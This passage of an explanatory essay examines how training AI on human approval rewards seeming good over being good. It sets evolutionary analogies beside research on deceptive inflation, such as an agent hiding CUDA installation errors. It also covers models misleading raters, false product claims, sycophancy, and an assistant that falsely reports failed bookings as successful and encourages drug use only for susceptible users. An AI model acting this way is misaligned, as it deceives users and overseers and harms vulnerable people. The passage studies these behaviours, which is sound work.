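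The developer can lose users to another chatbot, but only if they notice that the advice was bad. Somebody who takes ibuprofen for another year and blames the headaches on stress won't notice. A drongo that feeds a cuckoo chick until it flies away, by contrast, leaves fewer descendants even if she never detects the fraud.

But natural selection can leave animals easy to fool for a very long time, even when their mistakes harm them. Lund and colleagues contrast drongos with hosts of the common cuckoo, many of which rarely reject eggs. A common cuckoo that lays 20 eggs can expect hosts to raise 5.4 of its chicks. One explanation they suggest is that African cuckoos and drongos have had longer to evolve against each other.

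### Sweetness and other inborn rewards

Animals can't perceive their own fitness. Many insects die before their eggs hatch, so they can't learn from how many offspring they have. Even a long-lived animal would have to wait years to find out whether it had chosen a good mate. Instead, animals learn from inborn rewards such as sweetness, warmth and sexual pleasure, which in the past usually accompanied survival and reproduction. Sweetness is a cue that food contains sugar, but saccharin tastes sweet without containing any.

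Natural selection changes what animals find rewarding over generations, and each animal learns within its lifetime to get more of whatever it finds rewarding. David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this in 1991 with creatures whose genes fixed how they evaluated their situation, while experience changed how they acted. A creature whose genes made predators seem attractive would learn to approach them more and more efficiently, until one ate it. Over many generations, the surviving creatures were those whose evaluations led them toward food and away from danger.

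It is therefore slightly misleading to describe organisms as trained to maximize fitness. Natural selection spreads particular traits in particular surroundings, and fitness measures how strongly it favors them. When soot blackened the trees in industrial England, dark peppered moths became common because birds had trouble seeing them, and when the air cleared, pale moths became common again. This happened without the moths pursuing any goal. People do have goals, but they seldom try to have as many descendants as possible. Few men donate to sperm banks, for example, even though it is one of the easiest ways to have dozens of children.

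Researchers disagree about how badly inborn rewards fail in new surroundings. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, which looks like a complete break with what natural selection favored. But most people still want children and put great effort into raising them, and they still want food, friends and respect. On this view, people pursue much the same things their ancestors did, but with different results.

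The reward model in RLHF works roughly like an inborn taste, but the two came about differently. Ancestors whose taste led them to poor food left fewer descendants, so the consequences of eating gradually corrected the taste. Developers fit the reward model to raters' choices, and later consequences don't correct it unless someone arranges for them to.

Imitations can also fool inborn tastes. The West African plant *Pentadiplandra brazzeana* makes a protein that tastes intensely sweet to people but provides almost no energy. This may trick some animals into spreading the plant's seeds while the plant uses little energy to attract them. Gorillas have mutations in their sweet receptor that may stop them from tasting the protein. If so, the plant evolved to exploit the gorillas' taste reward, and natural selection then corrected that reward because the gorillas that were fooled left fewer young.

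### Glaucon's challenge

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks Socrates whether anyone has a reason to be just rather than merely seem just. He tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that anyone with such a ring would behave the same way. He then imagines a completely unjust man with a perfect reputation, who gets power, good marriages for his children and profitable partnerships. He compares this man with a completely just man whom everyone thinks a villain and who dies under torture. To prove that justice is worth having for itself, Socrates must show that the just man is better off.

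Socrates spends most of the *Republic* arguing that injustice ruins a person's soul. If he is right, people have a reason to be just, but that doesn't explain why a process that rewards people for their reputations would produce just people. Glaucon's challenge is still serious for that process. If rewards depend only on seeming good, the process ought to favor people who seem good with the least sacrifice.

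One reply is that being good is often the easiest way to seem good. In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that feelings such as guilt and sympathy make people keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them, and that these feelings show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to fake. Others can then pick out trustworthy partners, so honest people benefit from deals that cheats aren't offered.

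Frank illustrates this with a game in which two people start a venture together. If both cooperate, each gets 4. If both cheat, each gets 2. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 6 and the other gets nothing. A cooperator who pays 1 for a close look at potential partners can find another cooperator and be sure of $4 - 1 = 3$. If a share $h$ of the population cooperates, a cooperator who doesn't look gets $4h$ on average. Looking is therefore worthwhile only when $h$ is below 0.75.

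When fewer than 75% of people are cooperators, the cooperators look carefully and earn 3, while the cheats are left with one another and earn 2, so cooperators become more common. Above 75%, nobody looks carefully, and the cheats do better. The population settles at about 75% cooperators, and some cheating persists because people stop checking when most others are honest. If looking carefully lowered their earnings by more than 2, careful cooperators would earn less than cheats do among other cheats, and the cheats would take over. By the same reasoning, approval protects honesty poorly where checking is difficult, as it is for many of the answers that raters see.

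Sperber and Baumard (2012), in *Moral Reputation*, answer Glaucon in evolutionary terms. Moral behavior may have evolved because it secures a reputation as a good partner, and the best way to get that reputation may be to have real moral motives. Someone who behaves well only when watched must always judge correctly whether anyone is watching, and can lose many future partners through one mistake. Biologists call this pressure partner choice, because people are free to deal with someone else. But Sperber and Baumard add that reputation may be too important to leave to the moral sense alone, so people probably also evolved a direct concern with how they look, which leaves room for a fair amount of pretense.

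### Helping without checking the price

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested part of this reply in two experiments. People trust a friend who helps without first asking what the help will involve. In one experiment, participants chose whether to look up the exact cost of cooperating before deciding, and in the other, the researchers timed how long participants thought about the cost. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Those who did so also seemed more trustworthy to observers and were in fact more trustworthy.

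Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the first experiment with about 1,300 pairs of people, and fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. It went as follows:

1. Player A receives 10 pence and learns that a stranger trusted somebody with money and got nothing back. (The stranger was fictional.)
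2. A can pay to help the stranger. The price is somewhere between 0 and 10 pence, and A can look it up before deciding.
3. Player B also receives 10 pence and chooses how much to send to A. The experimenters triple whatever B sends.
4. A decides what share of the tripled money to return.

B could always see whether A had helped, and in half of the pairs B could also see whether A had looked up the price. 69% of the A players looked it up when B could see whether they had, compared with 78% when B couldn't. Helpers who hadn't looked returned 48.7% of the money, while helpers who had looked returned 43.5%, so not looking was modest evidence of trustworthiness.

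The 9-point drop means that some people skipped checking the price only because someone was watching, which is the kind of acting Glaucon had in mind. The figures for money returned combine watched and unwatched players, so they don't show whether the signal was equally reliable when players were watched.

Observers didn't make much use of the signal either. B players sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't looked and 60.6% to those who had. By the usual test, this difference could easily be chance, although a second statistical method favored a real effect. The gap was wider among participants who understood the rules very well, at 68.3% against 62.7%. One possible reason is that the signal made little difference to B's earnings. If B sent all 10 pence, a helper who hadn't looked returned 14.6 pence on average and one who had looked returned 13.1, so B profited from trusting either.

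Engeler and Raihani also had people pay to punish the person who had kept the money. The share who looked up the price fell from 67% to 54% when others could watch. People seem to have avoided looking in order to make a better impression, but observers did not clearly trust punishers who hadn't looked more than those who had. Nor were the punishers who hadn't looked clearly more trustworthy.

Behavior can honestly signal commitment and earn a good reputation without otherwise benefiting anyone else. In the mathematical model of *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, people earn trust by contributing to a common cause, because a willingness to make that sacrifice suggests that they will also return favors. The conditions for this to work don't depend on how much the group benefits, so it works even when the benefit is zero, as with some displays of loyalty.

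### What the reply needs

The reply to Glaucon depends on conditions that a small community often meets and that preference training mostly does not:

| Condition | In a small community | For a rater who reads one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | People expect to meet again | Fails: the rater judges the answer once and moves on |
| Many observers | Neighbors compare notes about the same person | Holds in part: there are many raters, but few of them see the same answer |
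| Leaks | Faces, voices and slips may reveal a motive | Mostly fails: the rater has only the text |
| Later punishment | A cheat who is found out loses partners | Fails unless the developer goes back and corrects the training |

*Predictable and predictive emotions* points out that people have long lived with the chance of meeting a stranger again, so natural selection may have favored cooperating even in encounters that looked like one-offs. AI training has no equivalent, because an answer's score doesn't change if the answer later causes the user problems.

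Leaks are the least certain condition even among people. Frank and two colleagues reported in 1993 that students who had talked for half an hour could predict better than chance who would cheat them in a game afterwards. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* reached the conclusion in its title. It also describes the basic weakness of Frank's theory, that defectors benefit from faking any signal cooperators use to recognize one another. A chatbot's contradictory answers to the same question might serve as a leak, but a rater who sees only one answer would miss the contradiction.

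The reply still works for some answers. If someone asks a chatbot what 17 times 23 is, and the rater can multiply, the easiest way to please the rater is to write 391. Being right is also the easiest way to look right when a programmer reads a short piece of code or a native speaker reads a translation. This isn't true of the headache question when the rater doesn't know about medication overuse.

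## What a rater sees and what the reward records

An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the rater's sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches an AI system in this situation. They derived the gap between ratings and quality from what the rater believes about the things the rater can't see, whereas in the medical chatbot example the gap was assumed and called presentation.

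### The model

Lang and colleagues describe a piece of work as a run, the sequence of states that the AI's environment passes through, such as the state of a computer after each command. The AI sees every state in full and chooses an action in each one by a rule called its policy. Each state has a reward, which expresses how much the rater would value that state if they knew about it. The sum of these rewards is the run's true return $G(s)$.

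The rater doesn't see the run $s$. They see an observation $O(s)$, such as a log file, and different runs can produce the same log. The rater therefore forms a belief, where $B(s' \mid o)$ is the probability they give to run $s'$ after seeing log $o$. They score the log by averaging the true returns of the runs that might lie behind it:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s)) \, G(s')$$

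This is the observed return. The rater in this model has the right values and weighs the possibilities sensibly, but lacks some of the facts. The rater chooses between two runs by the Bradley–Terry formula, with their observed returns as the scores.

If raters saw whole runs, their choices would depend on $G$ itself. With unlimited comparisons, a developer could then infer $G$ from how often raters prefer one run to another, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. When raters see only logs, the same calculation recovers $G_{\text{obs}}$. Reinforcement learning then optimizes the policy for average observed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, when the developer wanted to maximize average true return, $J$. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of how good the runs look.

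### A failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI's task is to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit that needs the driver. The driver always installs, but CUDA may fail. The AI can stop after the driver, attempt CUDA with error messages visible, or attempt it with a setting that discards them. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log with or without that setting.

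The numbers here are invented and serve only as an illustration:

| What happened | True return |
|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA both installed | 11 |
| Driver installed, CUDA never attempted | 1 |
| CUDA failed, error visible in the log | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 |

The hidden failure is the worst result, because the user doesn't find out that something needs fixing.

A log with a visible error has only one explanation, so the rater scores it at −4. If a log mentions only the driver, the AI may never have attempted CUDA, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. A rater who thinks these equally likely scores the log at $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-5) = -2$. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this rater prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 88% of the time. A rater who knew what had happened would score the hidden failure at −5 and prefer it only 27% of the time.

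More generally, let $q$ be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. The rater scores this log at $1 - 6q$, so hiding a failure pays whenever

$$1 - 6q > -4, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \tfrac{5}{6}$$

A rater can be 80% sure that the AI is hiding something and still reward it for doing so, because the innocent explanation would score so much higher than a visible failure that even a small chance of it raises the score. The threshold falls if the rater minds concealment more. If a hidden failure scored −9, hiding would raise the score only when $q$ was below one half.

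The AI chooses its policy before it knows whether CUDA will install. If the chance of success is 50%, the averages are as follows:

| Policy | True return | Observed return, $q$ = 50% | Observed return, $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Trying to install CUDA and leaving any errors visible is actually the best behavior. RLHF teaches the AI to do this if the rater is 90% suspicious, but to hide errors if the rater is 50% suspicious.

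### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

A rater can be wrong about a run in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which a run looks better than it is, and the underestimation error as the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(s) = \max(0, \, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)), \qquad E^-(s) = \max(0, \, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s))$$

A bar over the symbol means the average over all the runs a policy produces. For example, a hidden failure looks like −2 to a 50% suspicious rater but is worth −5, so its overestimation error is 3. Half the runs fail, so the policy of hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5.

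They then define two kinds of bad behavior, each relative to the truly best policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its observed return are both higher than the best policy's, so it gains approval while making the rater more overoptimistic. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, so an AI that learned to discard error messages only because such runs scored well would still meet it.

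A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and its true return is lower as well. Such a policy gives the rater a more accurate picture of its good work, but it gives up too much true return to do so. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning what to do next. Instead, the student spends the whole hour going through the work in detail, so the advisor is better informed but they have no time left to plan.

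The paper's central theorem connects these definitions to RLHF. It assumes that each state always produces the same observation, that the developer has unlimited comparisons, and that the rater compares observed returns by the Bradley–Terry formula. Under these assumptions, a policy with the highest observed return but not the highest true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy with the highest true return but not the highest observed return.

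The proof is short. For any run, $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up too, so the average overestimation error rises, the average underestimation error falls, or both. A rise in overestimation is deceptive inflation because $J_{\text{obs}}$ has also risen, and a fall in underestimation is overjustification because $J$ has also fallen.

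*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality in which the gap between observed and true return must grow by at least as much as the true return falls. In the CUDA example with a 50% suspicious rater, hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 and widens the gap by 1.5.

The theorem follows from the definitions with little more than arithmetic. It doesn't show how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one, or how much harm the difference does. It also doesn't mean that a policy is bad whenever raters overestimate it. Lang and colleagues construct cases where RLHF picks the best policy even though raters overestimate it, and others where RLHF picks an inferior policy that raters underestimate.

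### Why suspicion isn't enough

The CUDA table might suggest that raters should simply be more suspicious. That works when the installation has an even chance of succeeding. But suppose the chance is only 10%:

| Policy | True return | Observed return, $q$ = 50% | Observed return, $q$ = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA openly | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

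The AI should now stop after installing the driver. If the rater is 50% suspicious, RLHF teaches it to try to install CUDA and hide the errors. If the rater is 90% suspicious, RLHF teaches it overjustification, which here means trying to install CUDA with any errors left visible, even though the installation will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up.

The AI would not learn to stop, however suspicious the rater was. When an attempt with hidden errors fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and occasionally such an attempt leaves a log that shows CUDA installed. So these attempts always look better overall than stopping.

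Trust also causes problems. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the AI installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message and a failed one leaves an error. The AI can also turn on detailed logging, which confirms a successful installation but fills the log with text the user doesn't want. Suppose, again for illustration, that a success with default logging is worth 6, a success with detailed logging is worth 5, stopping after installing Python is worth 1, and a failed NumPy installation is worth 0. If NumPy installs successfully half the time, an attempt is worth 3 on average with default logging and 2.5 with detailed logging, while stopping is worth 1.

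When the log shows only Python, a trusting rater might be 90% sure that NumPy is there too and would score the log at 5.5. The best-looking policy is then to skip NumPy. A distrustful rater who is only 10% sure scores the same log at 1.5, and RLHF trains the AI to write the long log. The quiet attempt, which is what the user wants, is never the best-looking policy, because it leaves the same log as skipping NumPy when it succeeds and an error when it fails.

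Lang and colleagues show that raters can't, in general, compensate for what they can't see by choosing more cleverly. They imagine an AI that can do $a$, $b$ or $c$, where $c$ is the best action, $b$ and $c$ look identical, and an attempt at $c$ occasionally ends in $a$. If the raters' choices favor the look that $b$ and $c$ share, the AI learns $b$, which produces that look every time, and if they favor $a$, it learns $a$. The AI can therefore learn to imitate the best action instead of doing it, because the imitation produces the same look more reliably, even when raters choose as cleverly as they can.

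Lang and colleagues also simulated both installation examples, using a simulated rater and a reward model trained on its choices. In the CUDA example, the AI's behavior switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, it did so in all but four of the settings they tried. These results confirm the calculations, but the simulated rater was built to follow the theoretical model, so they aren't evidence about people or real language models.

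### When the gap closes

The gap closes if the rater sees everything relevant to the score, even if they don't see everything the AI did. For example, when CUDA installs successfully, the log doesn't show whether the AI had turned off error messages. The result is worth 11 either way, so the rater scores it correctly whatever they believe about the setting. Errors occur only when runs look the same to the rater but differ in value.

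It also closes, on average, if the rater knows the AI's policy and reasons correctly. Suppose the chance of success is 50% and the rater knows that the AI always hides errors. A log that doesn't mention CUDA must then come from a hidden failure, so the rater scores it at −5. The average observed return is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3$, equal to the true return. If the rater instead knows that the AI always stops after the driver, the rater correctly scores the same log at 1. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds for any policy, provided the rater also knows how the environment works and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Such a rater can still misjudge single runs, but the mistakes cancel out on average.

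Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the policy. A reward model fitted to raters' choices from last month reflects how suspicious they were then, which may be far too little once the AI has started to discard its error messages.

### Modeling what the rater believes

Raters judge what they think happened, but standard RLHF treats their choices as judgments of what did happen. A developer who knew what the rater thought could correct for this. In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, and raters who thought it had grasped the ball approved. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that the approval still shows that the rater likes grasping, so the developer should credit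 it to grasping and not to what the hand did.

The table of probabilities $\mathbf{B}$ represents the rater's beliefs, with one row for each log and one column for each run. The rater's choices reveal the scores of the logs, which are the entries of $\mathbf{B}G$. If the developer knows $\mathbf{B}$, they can try to solve for $G$.

This works in the NumPy example. The developer can learn from logs with only one explanation that stopping after Python is worth 1. If the rater is 90% sure that NumPy is installed and scores the ambiguous log at 5.5, the developer can calculate that a quiet success is worth $(5.5 - 0.1 \times 1)/0.9 = 6$. This is its true value, even though the rater never saw a quiet success directly.

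The CUDA example doesn't have a unique solution. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI turned off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, we can infer from their choices only that the two kinds of success are worth 11 on average. Both could be worth 11, or success with error messages off could be worth 21 and ordinary success 1. The rater would make the same choices either way. But a system that settled on 21 and 1 would learn to turn off error messages, even if the developer had modeled the rater's beliefs perfectly.

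Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. If $G'$ is a change to the returns for which $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, then every log gets the same score under $G$ and $G + G'$, and no amount of feedback can distinguish them. The ambiguity consists of all such changes that could come from changing the rewards of individual states. It is zero in the NumPy example and can be arbitrarily harmful in the CUDA example. In another of their constructed cases, some solutions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF does.

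They tried the corrected method on four versions of the two examples, all cases where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, but they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the developer's model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

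The harder problem is to find out what raters believe. Nobody has a probability in mind for every possible history of a computer, so Lang and Forré assume that people think in terms of features. In their example, the features of a piece of code are whether it has a security flaw, has a syntax error, is simple and is valid. Suppose a rater looks at four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Because the rater never believes that a flaw is present, their feedback is consistent with any attitude to security flaws, including liking them. If the rater then notices a flaw in a fifth piece, the developer can work out how much the rater minds flaws and apply this to the flaw the rater missed. This works even if raters miss many instances of a problem, as long as they sometimes recognize it and the developer knows which instances they missed.

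For practical use, Lang and Forré suggest simulating the rater's beliefs with a capable AI model, either by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal. One worry is that a model might imitate a person's mistakes in its output while still representing the truth internally. Li and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which isn't feasible for open-ended tasks.

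Lang and colleagues also mention ways to avoid modeling beliefs. A developer could combine many cheap ratings based on logs with a few expensive ones based on everything the AI did. Raters could also question the AI about what they can't see, but then the developer needs a way to make sure the answers are true.

### Three causes of the gap

A rater can misjudge the value of an answer because they lack information, because they lack the time or skill to use the information they have, or because the answer's results haven't happened yet. Each of these causes needs a different remedy.

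Lang and colleagues model the case in which the rater is missing information. The error message existed, but the rater never received it. Access to more information, such as a log that the AI can't edit, helps in this case, but a longer deadline or a better-qualified rater doesn't. The AI's advantage over the rater is also clearest here, because it can act on facts that only it can see.

Raters with full access may still lack time or skill. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, where the rater can see every line but lacks the skill to tell whether it is correct. A log of several thousand lines causes a similar problem for a rater who has ten minutes. More data can make this worse, because the important line becomes harder to find. Expertise, more time or better tools for checking would help.

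When the results don't exist yet, neither access nor expertise is enough for a rater to judge them. Liang and colleagues describe this problem in, for example, chatbots that advise customers and learn from how satisfied the customers are on the spot. The model of Lang and colleagues can also cover this case if the run continues past the rating and everything afterwards is treated as unobserved. The AI can't see the future either, so it has no fact to hide, but it can still affect what the rater expects.

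The causes often occur together. A headache specialist knows enough to reject the advice to keep taking ibuprofen every day, but still couldn't know whether this user would follow better advice, or how many headaches they would have three months later. If the user had also mentioned a stomach ulcer in an earlier conversation that the specialist never saw, the specialist would also lack that information, and might approve a reply that was dangerous for them.

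## What training on approval has done to models

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested with human participants whether RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. Other researchers have often cited it as evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but a 2026 reanalysis found serious problems with its set-up.

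### Convincing wrong answers

Wen and colleagues trained small models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program that had to pass about 34 tests. The researchers knew the right answers in both tasks, so they could compare what people approved of with what was correct.

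For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One learned from people's judgments of arguments about such stories, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They intended this to imitate raters, who in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

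Then 35 readers hired through the freelance site Upwork judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 student programmers judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
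| Judgments that were mistaken, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, the readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

The raters weren't careless. In the reading task, a correct judgment paid \$3 and an incorrect one \$1.50, so every judgment was in effect audited. The readers used their full three minutes, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people. A penalty for mistakes only helps if the rater can find the right answer in the time available.

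Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often clumsy, and some switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs were more tangled, so raters gave up following the logic and relied on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set.

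As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this work. When they repeated the training for the reading task, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

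They found a likely cause in the code, which cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500 before passing it to the model. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. So the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, though training could still make the arguments sound better.

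Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with a general reward model and a newer base model, Llama 3.1. They gave both models the full story and had Llama reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49%, about chance, to 72%. In their replication of the original set-up, accuracy had fallen slightly while the reward went up.

They also reintroduced the missing-story problem while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell, so there was still no reward hacking by their definition, which requires reward to rise while accuracy drops. This seems to conflict with their summary, where they attribute the hacking entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the reasoning step apparently mattered too, but they didn't test those separately. Their definition is also narrow. With the stories cut, reward still rose while accuracy hardly changed, which is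 close to what Wen and colleagues originally reported.

Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, replied that these limits were part of the design. Wen argued that withholding the story from the reward model is realistic because a rater with a few minutes can't check a long article, and that judges in earlier experiments hadn't had the full text either. Wen also pointed out that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions neither restriction and that the judges in the earlier work had other information to go on.

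Wen's reply is reasonable for the reward model, because busy raters do judge arguments about documents they haven't read. It is weaker for the model being trained, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document is unlikely to hide nine tenths of it from that model.

The critics still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They think this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users rather than paid annotators. They did not repeat the human study, the training with the task-specific reward or the programming training. In the programming task, the code truncated only 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions, but it also limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow.

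The critique doesn't change the finding that raters in Wen's study accepted more wrong answers. But it means we can learn little from the reading results about how often ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. The programming result is more reliable, though the size of the effect is in doubt.

### False claims about products

In another experiment, the model did have the information it needed. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which shares most of its authors with *RLHS*, studied an AI shopping assistant. The customer asks for a product with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features, which the researchers edited so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had a blank entry for it. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small model, before and after RLHF that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction.

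| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

This implies that, if the three cases are equally common, the table supported 73% of the assistant's positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. The figure would be 33% for an assistant that said yes to every customer, so after training a customer learned little from a yes.

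The researchers estimated what the model internally treated as true from the probabilities it assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions. Training changed these estimates much less than it changed the model's claims, so the model had not simply become confused about the products.

Customers were happier with the model trained on approval, at least at first, and more than 80% of its replies got the top satisfaction rating, a rise of 48%. However, the model also made more true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The harm these statements did to customers' purchases nearly doubled. Such statements are harder to catch than falsehoods because a fact-checker would pass them.

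The main objection to the reading experiment doesn't apply here, because the assistant made false claims even when the table contradicted them. This is still an extreme case, since the reward depended only on immediate satisfaction and the customer could check only the price. On two other sets of questions, about political topics and a wide range of advice, misleading language increased by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

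### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave early evidence that raters reward it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset of human preferences, had GPT-4 label them on 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and the effect of matching beliefs was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

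The study also compared answers to 266 common misconceptions. Each misconception had a persuasive, sycophantic answer that agreed with it, a truthful answer that only corrected the user, and a truthful answer that also explained why the user was wrong. The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant Anthropic released in 2023, scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the full explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

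The researchers picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so they were much more persuasive than typical ones. On the other hand, the human raters didn't hold the misconceptions. Someone who did would probably have been harder to convince of the truth.

Optimizing for such preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so it must partly come from earlier stages of training.

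A newer and larger analysis suggests that raters only weakly prefer answers that agree with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score how strongly each answer agreed with the user, from 0 to 6, in three collections of human preferences, including the one that Sharma and colleagues had used. The share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one exceeded the share in which it was the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Tied scores were the most common result in all three collections.

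Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59% win rate corresponds to a 0.36-point advantage in the reward model's score, if the answers are otherwise equal. Reinforcement learning can exploit even this small advantage when agreeing doesn't lower the score in other ways.

Raters are right to prefer an answer that agrees with the user when the user is correct, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found clear preferences for agreement in those cases. They suggest that the damage may come when a model rewarded for agreeing with correct users learns to agree with users in general.

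### Training on users' own ratings

Companies can also train models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users click. These ratings are free and plentiful, but the person who gives them is also the person the model is trying to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what could go wrong. (Micah Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen's paper.)

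Other language models played the users, and training started from a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to be safe. In one set of conversations, the user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the assistant sees. Users disliked hearing about errors, so within a few rounds of training the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. As in the CUDA example, the rater can't see the failure.

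In another set of conversations, users talked about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% gave a thumbs-up when the assistant encouraged them to give in. The model learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, and an average over users is a poor way to find behavior that affects only 2% of them.

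Two countermeasures had limited success:

- Mixing in ordinary safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests.
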